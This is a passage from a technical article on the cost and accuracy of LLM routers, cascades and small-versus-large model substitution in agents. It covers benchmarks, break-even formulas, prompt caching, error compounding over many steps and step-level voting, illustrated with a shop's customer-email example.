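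The calculation also multiplies the cost of single questions by the number of calls. The comparison didn't run an agent, so it can't show whether an early wrong answer makes later calls fail, or whether a system could save money by keeping track of when the small model had just failed.

### Routers against a single model

Brick's finding that one well-chosen model can beat a selection system also appears in larger tests. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing systems on the same questions, with the same models to choose from, and compared each system with the single model that had the highest average accuracy. Several recent systems, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did not beat that model or reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. The researchers picked the model with hindsight, which gives it a small advantage, but a team could usually find it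 by grading a sample of answers.

The leading routers also differed little in accuracy. In a test with 20 models of about 7 billion parameters each, they were nearly as accurate as a simple scheme that gives each set of questions to the model that does best on it. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that routers mostly learn broad categories, such as mathematics or programming. Avengers, one of the leading routers, works mainly by grouping similar questions and needs no neural-network training. Changing the embedding model that routers use to represent questions made little difference.

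This is partly at odds with the argument for Brick. Massa and Cristofanilli reject routing by subject because an easy and a hard question can belong to the same subject, so routing by subject spends too much on the easy one. They are right that difficulty varies within a subject, but the results of Li and colleagues suggest that current routers are poor at detecting it. On questions that at most 3 of the 20 models got right, the best routers chose a model that got the answer right less than 25% of the time. Choosing a model at random would have done so at most 15% of the time.

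All the routers performed far worse than a perfect chooser that knows which models will be right. No router could close all of that gap, because the perfect chooser also benefits from lucky answers, as it did when choosing between two runs of the same model.

In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar problems when they tested twelve routers on 8,400 questions. Most routers cost about as much as their own strongest model and were about as accurate, which suggests that they sent too many questions to it. NIRT-BERT cost 378% as much as its strongest model and was still only about as accurate. CARROT and the vLLM Semantic Router did clearly better, costing roughly 35% less than their strongest model and losing under 2% in accuracy. The vLLM router sorts requests into fixed categories and picks the model with the best score in each, which again suggests that simple categories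 are worth trying first.

The overall ranking is less useful because each router chose from its own set of models, some from 2023. GPT-5, which has a built-in router, had the highest accuracy but ranked seventh because it could only choose OpenAI's models and cost much more. A low rank can therefore reflect the available models more than the routing.

Lu and colleagues also altered questions with paraphrases, synonyms and typing errors, and checked whether each router still picked the same model. Many often picked a different one, and the vLLM router was the least consistent of the eleven they measured. A customer's spelling could therefore affect which model answers the shop's email. This matters little if both models would answer well, but it adds noise to any threshold. Most routers took less than a tenth of a second to choose, which hardly matters for email.

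*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results, from tests of more than 16 routers with 18 models. Its trained routers did 14.6% better than the strongest single model, a relative gain that would raise a score of 60 to about 69. Among these models, the largest was the most expensive but only mediocre, and smaller models answered many of the questions it got wrong. A router has much more to gain in that situation than when one model is best at nearly everything, which may explain much of the difference from LLMRouterBench's results.

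Even here, no router was best on every task or budget, and simple routers did better than complicated ones when costs had to stay low. Systems that split a question into parts and called several models did not consistently beat those that called one, and they often added cost and redundant text. Feng and colleagues found that the value of these systems depended on the ability of the model that split the question.

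The shop can run the same comparison on its 1,000 graded emails before it buys or trains anything. It already knows how often each model is right, so it can calculate the accuracy and cost of using one model for everything, and of a fixed rule such as sending return questions to the small model and billing disputes to the large one. A trained router is worth maintaining only if it beats both on emails that weren't used to choose the rule or train the router.

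## Working out what a cascade costs and saves

A cascade pays for the small model and the acceptance check on every request, and for the large model only on the requests it escalates. Its expected cost per request is

S + A + eL

where S is the cost of the small model's call, A the cost of the check, e the escalation rate and L the cost of the large model's call. Sending everything to the large model costs L per request, so the cascade is cheaper as long as

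e < 1 − (S + A)/L

The right-hand side is the break-even escalation rate. Suppose a small-model call costs 1 unit, a large-model call costs 10, and the check costs almost nothing. The shop's cascade escalates 300 of its 1,000 emails, so it pays 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 units instead of 10,000. This saves 60%, less than the 70% drop in large-model calls, because the shop also pays for 1,000 small-model drafts. The cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of the emails.

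### Extra samples

If the check draws five answers to each email and compares them, the small model's cost rises to 5,000 units and the total to 8,000. The break-even escalation rate falls from 90% to 50%. The table repeats the calculation at other price ratios. Its costs assume 30% escalation and are shares of the cost of using the large model alone.

| Large-model price ÷ small-model price | Cost, one answer | Break-even, one answer | Cost, five answers | Break-even, five answers |
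|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 31% | 99% | 36% | 94% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 55% | 75% | 155% | none |

At a ratio of 4, five small-model answers cost more than one large-model answer, so the cascade loses money even if it never escalates.

Repeated self-checks add up in the same way. Kolawole and colleagues found that AutoMix's published code runs its check eight times. If each check costs as much as a small-model answer, S + A is 9 units. If the large model costs 10 times as much as the small one, the cascade then breaks even when it escalates 10% of queries.

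Their own system asks several small models instead of sampling one repeatedly. They model the cost of n similar models as S × n^(1−ρ), where ρ runs from 0, when the models run one after another, to 1, when they run fully in parallel. As a share of the large model's cost, the cascade then costs

n^(1−ρ) × S/L + e

The paper's final formula has n^ρ instead, which must be a mistake, since it would make running three models in sequence cost the same as running one. If each of the three models costs a fifth as much as the large model, the first term is 0.6 in sequence and 0.2 in parallel. If each costs a fiftieth as much, the term is 0.06 or 0.02, so running them in parallel makes little difference.

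Running models in parallel shortens the wait, and on a rented machine it may use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. It doesn't reduce the bill from an API provider, which charges for every token, so ρ should be 0 when calculating API costs. The three models in the first stage of the language-model test cost $0.10, $0.18 and $0.30 per million tokens, and a customer pays for all three, a total of $0.58 per million tokens.

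### Comparing with the right alternative

A cascade that costs less than the large model may still do worse than a single mid-priced model, as both cascades did in the Brick comparison. But *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found that two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost across five benchmarks.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades of automatic graders. On seven panels, a cascade matched the best language-model grader at 5.6% to 46.8% of the grader's cost. The 5.6% figure comes from the RiceChem set, where a single grader, Jev Choice, was exactly as accurate as one of the cascades. Savings this large may come mostly from a cheap model that could have done the job alone.

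### Price per token and cost per task

S and L are costs per call, but price lists give only prices per token. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. The share is 32% in the revised version, which adds tasks for agents.

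Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost $643 to run on all nine sets, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. Most of the difference came from reasoning tokens, which the user never sees. On one lottery problem, both models reached the right answer with similar explanations, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. At list prices, GPT-5.2's answer cost about 1.4 cents and Gemini 3 Flash's about 3.7 cents. When the researchers excluded reasoning tokens from the cost, 70% of the reversals, in which the model with the lower list price cost more to run, disappeared.

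*The Price of Thinking* (2026) probably exaggerates the problem for a team that tunes its models, because it ran each model at one setting, chosen to bring out its full reasoning. The paper notes this limit, and also that it analyses cost separately from quality. A cheaper model is also less likely to end up costing more when the price gap is large. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), GLM-5.3-flash wrote 1.5 times as much as Claude Opus 5 over 50 tasks, but its run cost $2, compared with $50 for Opus.

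Reasoning isn't the only thing that can make a model with a lower list price cost more to use. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a router for tool calls, found that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano, which has a higher list price. Qwen wrote more and split the same input into about twice as many tokens.

Cost per right answer is a better measure than cost per call, because a weak model can write a lot and still fail. In *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, Qwen3.5-9B used an average of 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5% of them, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B used 26,200 and solved 67.5%. The small model therefore used about 540,000 tokens per solved problem and the large one 39,000, so the small model would have to be about 14 times cheaper per token to match the large one's cost per solved problem. For agents, the equivalent measure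 is cost per completed task. In the live test of software repairs by Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.6 alone cost 74 cents per resolved task, a trained router 34 cents and a rule-based router $2.36.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025) point out in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that dividing cost by accuracy treats a model that succeeds a fifth of the time as one that needs five attempts, when a model that can't solve a particular problem may fail it every time. Adding a price for each failure avoids this flaw.

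The shop can measure S and L from the bills for its 1,000 graded emails. It should average over many emails, because Chen and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens varied up to 9.7-fold between runs of the same query.

### Prompt caching

A prompt cache makes resent text cheaper, but storing the text on the first call costs extra. In Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), dated August 31, storing text for five minutes (a cache write) costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it in a later call (a cache read) costs 0.1 times that price for most models. Each model needs its own stored copy, so switching models means paying to store the text again.

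Suppose an agent has a long conversation cached with a large model, and the next call could go to a small model at a tenth of the price. If the large model's input price is 1 per token, reading the cached conversation costs 0.1 per token. The small model has to cache the conversation first, which costs 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 per token, so the context is 25% more expensive on the small model. The small model makes up the difference on the second consecutive call, when reading its own cache costs 0.01 per token.

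Newer prices make switching less attractive. Claude Fable 5.1 cost ten times as much as Haiku 4.5 per input token, but reading stored tokens with it cost 0.025 times its input price. A million stored tokens cost $0.25 to read with Fable and $1.25 to write with Haiku. Counting only the stored context, switching to Haiku saves money only if the software stays with it for at least eight calls in a row.

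In December 2026, the length of the context determines whether it costs less to write it to Haiku 5.5's cache or read it from Fable 5.2's. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads on Fable. If cache writes on Haiku cost the usual 1.25 times its input price, they come to $0.125 per million for short prompts, less than Fable's reads. Above 100,000 tokens, Haiku's prices are five times as high, so writes would cost $0.625 per million, about three times Fable's read price. With 150,000 tokens of context and a 500-token answer, one call would cost about 9.5 cents on Haiku with nothing cached and 5 cents on Fable with the context already cached.

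Other providers' terms differ. In the prices Yang and colleagues used, a cache read cost about a tenth of the input price for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but a fifth for MiniMax M2.7.

Switching back to the large model is also expensive. Yang and colleagues break down the cost of one software repair that took 13 model calls. Cheaper models handled the first eight calls for 0.5 cents in total, compared with 6.1 cents for Opus 4.6. The ninth call needed Opus, which had to store 4,921 tokens from scratch, so that call cost 3.7 cents instead of the 1.0 cent it would have cost if Opus had handled all the earlier calls. The mixed run still cost 40% less overall, 5.8 cents instead of 9.5.

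Caching matters most in agents because they resend so much text. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens in coding runs and 27% to 38% of the cost.

Prompt caching can also affect the cost of a simple cascade. Suppose every email to the shop comes with the same 5,000 tokens of instructions and policy. At Anthropic's usual multiples, caching them for Fable 5.2 costs 5 cents and reading them from the cache costs 0.1 cents, and the cache expires five minutes after its last use. If 1,000 emails arrive at random times over 24 hours and all go to Fable, about 3% arrive after the cache has expired. If only 300 go to Fable, the average gap between them is 4.8 minutes and about 35% arrive after it has expired. The shop then pays about $5.50 a day for Fable to process these instructions, more than the $2.50 it would pay if Fable answered every email.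 The cascade is still much cheaper overall, because Fable's replies cost about $12 a day instead of $40. Caching the instructions for an hour, at twice the input price, would cut the $5.50 to about 40 cents.

### Waiting time

Delays add up in the same way as costs. If the small model takes 2 seconds and the large one 10, a cascade that escalates 30% of requests takes 5 seconds on average, but customers whose requests are escalated wait 12. This hardly matters for email, but in a live chat the customers with the hardest questions would wait longest.

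Published average response times sometimes leave out part of the wait. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, Kolawole and colleagues report an average of 2.71 milliseconds for their cascade and 3.17 for the best single model. Their average counts only the time each photograph spent in the stage that answered it. Including the earlier stages raises the average to about 4.4 milliseconds, so the cascade was slower than the single model unless its stages overlapped in time. Their machine rental costs also leave out the earlier stages. On CIFAR-10, another set of images, they report $0.79 an hour for the cascade and $2.49 for the single model, but counting every stage raises the cascade's cost to about $1.20.

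### Grading and upkeep

Kolawole and colleagues set their threshold with about 100 graded examples. They say AutoMix needs at least 50 for each step between models and FrugalGPT needs at least 500. A team has to repeat this set-up work for every new task or model. The paper's cost comparison leaves it out, which makes the rival methods look cheaper than they are.

For a small service, grading can cost more than the cascade saves. If a person paid $30 an hour needs a minute to grade each reply, grading both models' answers to 1,000 emails costs $1,000. If the service receives 1,000 emails a day and each model reads and writes 1,000 tokens per email, Fable 5.2 alone costs $48 a day. A cascade that starts with Haiku 5.5 and escalates 30% of the emails to Fable costs about $15 a day, so the savings cover the grading in about a month. With 100 emails a day, that would take ten months, and by then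 the service would probably have changed models and had to grade again.

### The price of an accepted error

Zellinger and Thomson include the cost of mistakes in the total cost of a request. They add the price of the model calls, the waiting time multiplied by a price per second, and a fixed price if the answer is wrong. This fixed price is the most the user would pay to avoid an error.

This price can change which system is best. Suppose the small model costs half a cent per email and the large one 5 cents. The shop's earlier agreement check took two answers per email from the small model and escalated 221 of 1,000 emails to the large one, at a cost of about $21. It left 127 wrong answers, compared with 120 for the large model and 220 for the small one. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 emails.

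| Price of a wrong answer | Small model alone | Cascade | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | **$16** | $27 | $56 |
| $1 | $225 | **$148** | $170 |
| $10 | $2,205 | $1,291 | **$1,250** |

The small model alone is cheapest when a wrong answer costs less than about 17 cents, the large model alone is cheapest when it costs more than about $4, and the cascade is cheapest in between. The upper limit is very uncertain because it depends on a gap of 7 errors in 1,000 between the cascade and the large model, which we can't distinguish from zero with this sample. A better check would remove the upper limit. With the threshold that keeps the top 700 answers, the shop's other cascade was right as often as the large model, so it would be cheaper than the large model whatever a wrong answer costs.

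Zellinger and Thomson compared cascades with a large model alone on the hardest competition problems in the MATH set. Qwen3-235B was the large model, and the small models checked their own answers. If waiting cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally beat the cascades once an error cost more than 10 cents. When waiting cost 50 cents a minute, that threshold rose to $10 because the small models answered faster. They conclude that teams automating meaningful work should usually pick the most powerful model.

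One of their own results weakens that advice. With Llama 3.1 405B answering first, the cascade did better than Qwen3 for errors costing up to $10,000 in most of the cases they tried. Llama answered the questions less accurately than another first-stage model, but was much better at recognising its own mistakes. The same Llama model also graded all the answers, which may have biased the results in its favour, and the test had only 250 questions. Still, the quality of the check seems to matter more here than the price of errors.

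The price of an error is hard to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, roughly 1 in 1,500, to get $333 per error. This counts only what the doctor's side pays and leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so the real price is probably much higher.

The value of a right answer also varies by request. A wrong promise of a refund costs the shop far more on a $2,000 sofa than on a $45 lamp. The shop's software has the value of each order, so it can use that to set the threshold instead of a flat 40 cents per right answer. If the large model is 0.1 percentage points more likely to be right, escalating is worth $2 for the sofa and 4.5 cents for the lamp. At 5 cents a reply, the shop should escalate only the email about the sofa.

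## How errors build up over many steps

An agent handles a task through a series of model calls, called steps, which together make up its trajectory. To arrange the return of a lamp, the shop's agent might find the order, read the policy, work out the deadline, issue the credit and write to the customer. A small model that is nearly as good as the large one on single requests can be much worse over a long trajectory, because each step is another chance to make an error.

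### When every step has to be right

Under the simplest assumptions, one wrong step ruins the task, and each step is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n steps are right is then pⁿ.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% |

A one-point gap in per-step accuracy, 99% versus 98%, becomes a 24-point gap in the chance of completing all 50 steps correctly. Using the 98% model for only 10 of the 50 steps gives 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or 54.7%, about 6 points lower than using the 99% model for every step.

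Such a gap is hard to detect in advance. If the shop graded both models on 1,000 single steps and they never failed on the same step, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. Over 50 steps, that could mean anything from no loss to a loss of 40 points.

By the same formula, the longest task an agent can finish at success rate s is ln s / ln p steps. At a 50% success rate, that is about 69 steps for the 99% model and 34 for the 98% model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

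A low success rate matters less if a cheap test at the end catches every failure and the agent can start again. Over 50 steps, the 98% model then needs 2.7 attempts per success and the 99% model needs 1.7, so the small model is cheaper as long as the large one costs more than 1.7 times as much per step. This break-even ratio grows with the number of steps. At a price ratio of 4, the small model loses its advantage at about 137 steps, and at a ratio of 80, at about 432. Like cost per right answer, this calculation assumes that failures are random. It also assumes that failed attempts do no damage.

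### Repairs, harmless errors and clusters

Agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. If a check catches and repairs 80% of the small model's errors, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4% per step. Success over 50 steps then rises from 36% to 82%, compared with 60.5% for the large model without a check. The repairs take little compute, because a 50-step run has about one error to fix.

The benefit depends heavily on the catch rate. At 50%, the checked small model only matches the unchecked large one. Catching errors also seems to get harder as runs get longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models grade the steps of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of runs, models graded steps less accurately, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell even more. Smaller open models generally declined more than leading ones, so a small model is a doubtful choice for reviewing a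 long run.

Some errors don't change the outcome. If the agent looks up the same order twice, it wastes a call but still issues the right credit. If the small model makes errors on 2% of steps and half of them are harmless, its effective error rate is 1%, the same as that of a large model that makes errors on 1% of steps, all of them fatal. Counting wrong steps therefore overstates the damage by an amount that depends on the task.

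Errors may also cluster. Suppose the small model is wrong on 2% of steps overall, but all of its errors fall in a tenth of the tasks, where it gets 20% of steps wrong. It would almost always fail those tasks and always complete the others, so its success rate would be 90% instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent.

The effect is different if the errors cluster on the same steps of every task. Suppose 5 of the 50 steps are hard, and the small model gets each of them wrong 20% of the time but never fails on the rest. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.8⁵, or 33%, slightly lower than with evenly spread errors. But if the large model gets each of those 5 steps wrong 10% of the time, using it for them alone raises the success rate to 59%, as good as using it throughout. Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRIM* that errors in mathematical reasoning often have this pattern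 and that correcting a few critical steps is often enough to put a solution back on track.

Evidence from agents also suggests that errors cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites findings that coding agents' failures concentrate at a particular stage and that their runs show signs of trouble before they fail. It treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. According to the survey, runs tend to either go well or fail badly, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

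Finally, suppose 2 of the 50 steps are actions the agent can't undo, such as sending an email. With the small model at 98%, about 4% of runs will contain an error in at least one of those steps, and a check that runs afterwards can't help. Using the large model for those two steps cuts this to 2%. Running the 80% check on the small model's choice before it acts cuts it to 0.8%, so in this example checking before acting helps more than switching to the large model.

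### Why similar outputs can lead to different results

Each output in a trajectory becomes part of the input to the next step. Two outputs can mean nearly the same thing and still lead the next step to different answers.

Suppose a customer bought a lamp 58 days ago, just inside the shop's 60-day limit for store credit. One step summarises the order, and the next decides whether the customer qualifies. The large model writes "bought 58 days ago", and the small model writes "bought about two months ago". A judge would probably accept the two summaries as equivalent.

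| Who summarises | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The customer gets credit |
| Small | Large | The large model looks up the exact date, and the customer gets credit |
| Large | Small | The small model compares 58 with 60, and the customer gets credit |
| Small | Small | The small model takes two months to be more than 60 days and refuses |

Two steps can each work with the smaller model when tested alone but fail when both use it. A 50-step task has 1,225 pairs of steps, so testing every pair separately isn't practical. Developers have to run whole tasks with every planned substitution in place and compare the final results with the larger model's.

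For the same reason, testing the small model only on steps from the large model's recorded runs isn't enough. Those inputs contain the large model's earlier outputs, which may be clearer than the small model's own. Two runs of the large model also diverge, so the fair baseline is how often the large model's final results match each other.

Passing facts between steps in a fixed format reduces the drift. If the summary step had to fill in a field for the number of days since purchase, both models would have to write 58, and the next step would receive the same input from either.

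### Whether success falls exponentially

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from that time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that an exponential curve fitted these data about as well as METR's curve. An exponential curve implies a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The fit was rough, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, so the exponential curve predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, but METR estimated that the model reached 80% at 15 minutes.

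Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. A value of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means falling risk. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

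The choice of curve matters most when the required success rate is high. For an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, the exponential curve predicts 99% success on tasks of up to 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with a parameter of 0.6 predicts it only up to about 3 seconds. METR's curve gives a time about 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does. Ord concludes that the data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

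A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that an agent gets safer as it works, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 90%. At 10 steps the average success rate is 63%. Squaring that predicts 39% at 20 steps, but the true figure is 47%, because by then most of the successes come from easy tasks. The risk per step stays constant in both groups. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's type of curve, however well measured, can't rule out a risk that rises during a task.

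Zhao also tested the question directly by giving Qwen3-8B chains of small sums in which each answer feeds into the next. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Across 100 chains with 8 runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it went on to step 48. These results are equivalent to error rates per step of about 0.6% and 1.4%. The effect appeared again in two more experiments with the same model and in one with gpt-oss-20b, where the gap between chains of 48 and 96 steps was 31.5 points.

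Most of the effect on Qwen came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of it. The second half of a chain was also less reliable than the first. In the initial experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than if both halves had been equally reliable.

When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct value from step 24, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. Restarting this way requires a verified value. It may work partly because it removes the model's earlier reasoning from the input, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the shorter lists.

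These are two fairly small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect won't carry over to the shop's agent. But the result is a strong reason not to predict a small model's performance over 50 steps by raising its per-step success rate from short tests to the 50th power. The real error rate in a long task could be higher, and the only way to find out is to run full-length tasks.

### Errors passed between agents

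Many systems divide a task among several agents, so one agent's mistake can become another's input. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one.

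In chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 between the first answer and the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents therefore removed more unsupported material than they added, but they also lost a little correct content. The fall in the score may exaggerate the improvement, because the score depends partly on how similar each claim's embedding is to a list of reference facts, and a blander answer could do well on that. The chains only rewrote text, whereas an agent that acts on a wrong order number has less chance to correct the mistake.

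*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. The study ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test, with the same tools and total amount of reasoning. The tests covered web research, finance, planning, office work, software repair and command-line tasks.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Average success |
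|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents discuss as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| One agent directs the others | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| One agent directs, and the others also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The amplification figures use the text that the agents produce to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many tasks fail. With one agent in charge, the figure is 4.4, yet the system fails almost exactly as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues report that the task failure rate rises by only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and that amplification did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other factors.

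The type of task mattered much more. On a planning test in which each move depends on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, they did 57% to 81% better.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error between agents as an infection. Each agent picks up the error from an agent it communicates with at a rate β and drops it at a rate δ. The error spreads at first if β, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds δ. This infection model closely matched the observed spread, which was fast when messages passed through a central agent and slower in a decentralised network.

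This seems to conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues, where a central agent amplified errors the least. The likely difference is that their central agent cross-checked what it received, which they credit for the low figure. An agent that only forwards messages can spread an error to every other agent. A small model therefore seems riskier in the central position than in an outer one, unless something else checks its output.

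### Voting at every step

Errors don't build up if a system can correct them at each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution alone had failed beyond five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves.

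Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It made a separate series of calls for every move:

1. Each call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The software discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
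3. It keeps drawing answers until one has three more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.
4. The winning position becomes the input for the next move.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

To see why a small lead is enough, suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong answers are identical. An answer that wins by k votes is then right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). The table gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle.

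| Errors per answer | Margin of 2 | Margin of 3 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | almost 0% | 34% | 99% |

A model with ten times the error rate needs only one more vote in the margin. Most steps need about as many answers as the margin, so this model needs about a third more calls, and it costs less overall if each call is at least 26% cheaper. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the total cost for several models before the run. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price and o3-mini the lowest error rate, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest estimated total cost.

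On paper, voting with a margin of 2 would also let the 98% model finish 98% of runs of the shop's 50-step task, using about two calls per step, compared with 60.5% for the large model at one call per step. This calculation assumes that errors are independent between votes, but small models often repeat their mistakes. If a model is wrong more often than right on even one step, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

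MAKER came close to this problem. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, the model never made an error on the same move in two separate runs. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of such moves. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The model kept misreading which disk was on top and proposing the same illegal move, but it recorded the resulting position in two different ways. The exact comparison counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes.

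Tiny steps made the method affordable. If one call produces many moves, its vote is correct only if every move is right, so correct votes become rare. With a 1% error rate per move and the same vote margin, giving each call 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much in total as giving it one, and giving it 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much. Tiny steps also keep the input short, which avoids the kind of trouble Zhao found with longer lists.

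It was just as important that software could compare the answers exactly. A language-model judge that made one mistake in 10,000 comparisons would make about 200 over the run, and some could let a wrong move through. Exact comparison also prevents drift. The correct position has only one valid written form, so the next call receives the same input whichever answers won the vote.

The puzzle is also unusually convenient because Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, every step is the same kind of task, and a short program could solve the whole thing. They also tried a version in which agents split the problem into steps themselves. With enough votes, this version solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones, but like the puzzle, these problems have exact answers.

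In the shop's agent, finding the order number and counting the days since purchase would suit voting, but writing to the customer would not.

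## Using a small model inside an agent

An agent can use a small model for some steps of a task and a large model for the rest, or it can let the small model attempt the whole task and call the large model only if the attempt fails. The first approach has saved more in published tests, but someone has to decide which steps the small model can safely take over.

### Switching models partway through a solution

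Mathematics is the easiest place to try this, because a written solution splits into short steps and a wrong step has no effect outside the text. In TRIM, by Kapoor and colleagues, a small model writes one step at a time. After each step, a process reward model, a grader trained on partial solutions, estimates the chance that the step is right. If the score is below a threshold, the large model rewrites the step and the small model continues from there.

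The table covers Qwen2.5-3B paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It shows how much Claude had to write to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models, as a share of what it writes when it answers every question itself. AIME is a harder mathematics competition than the one MATH-500 draws on.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that escalates whole questions | 54% | 81% |
| TRIM, fixed threshold | 25% | 43% |
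| TRIM, trained decision rule | 17% | 38% |
| TRIM, allowing for errors in the scores | 18% | 28% |

The version in the last row treats each score as uncertain evidence about the whole solution. Replacing the latest step is worthwhile only if that step is wrong and every earlier step is right, because a new step can't fix an earlier mistake.

These figures count only the tokens that Claude writes. Claude must also read the question and the solution so far each time it rewrites a step, and the reward model, which is larger than the small model, must read every step. Claude alone wrote about 460 tokens per MATH-500 question. If TRIM has it rewrite two steps of 40 tokens each, it writes 83% fewer tokens. But if it reads 300 tokens for each rewrite, and reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the saving falls to about 58%, before counting the cost of the reward model.

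Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, describe STEER, a system that doesn't need a reward model. For each step, STEER averages the small model's raw scores for its chosen tokens, before they are converted to probabilities. In mathematics, it averages only the scores of mathematical symbols. Across many solutions in progress, these averages tend to form a confident cluster and an unconfident one. STEER fits a bell curve to each cluster and calculates the probability that a step belongs to the confident one. If that probability is too low, the large model writes the next step.

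STEER rewrites nothing after the first step, so it seldom has both models generate the same step. This matters when many of the small model's steps are rejected. RSD, an earlier method that rewrites rejected steps as TRIM does, used 9% more computation than the large model alone on one set of problems. Its reward model was trained on solutions from a different family of models and accepted few of the small model's steps.

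The table compares STEER with the large model alone. It also gives the accuracy of sending each whole question to one of the two models at random, using the same amount of computation as STEER.

| Models and tasks | Large model alone | STEER | Random choice | Computation saved by STEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), mathematics | 44.9% | 44.9% | 42.4% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B and 7B), mathematics | 38.7% | 39.3% | 37.1% | 38% |
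| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), other reasoning | 63.4% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), other reasoning | 54.0% | 45.5% | 44.3% | 30% |

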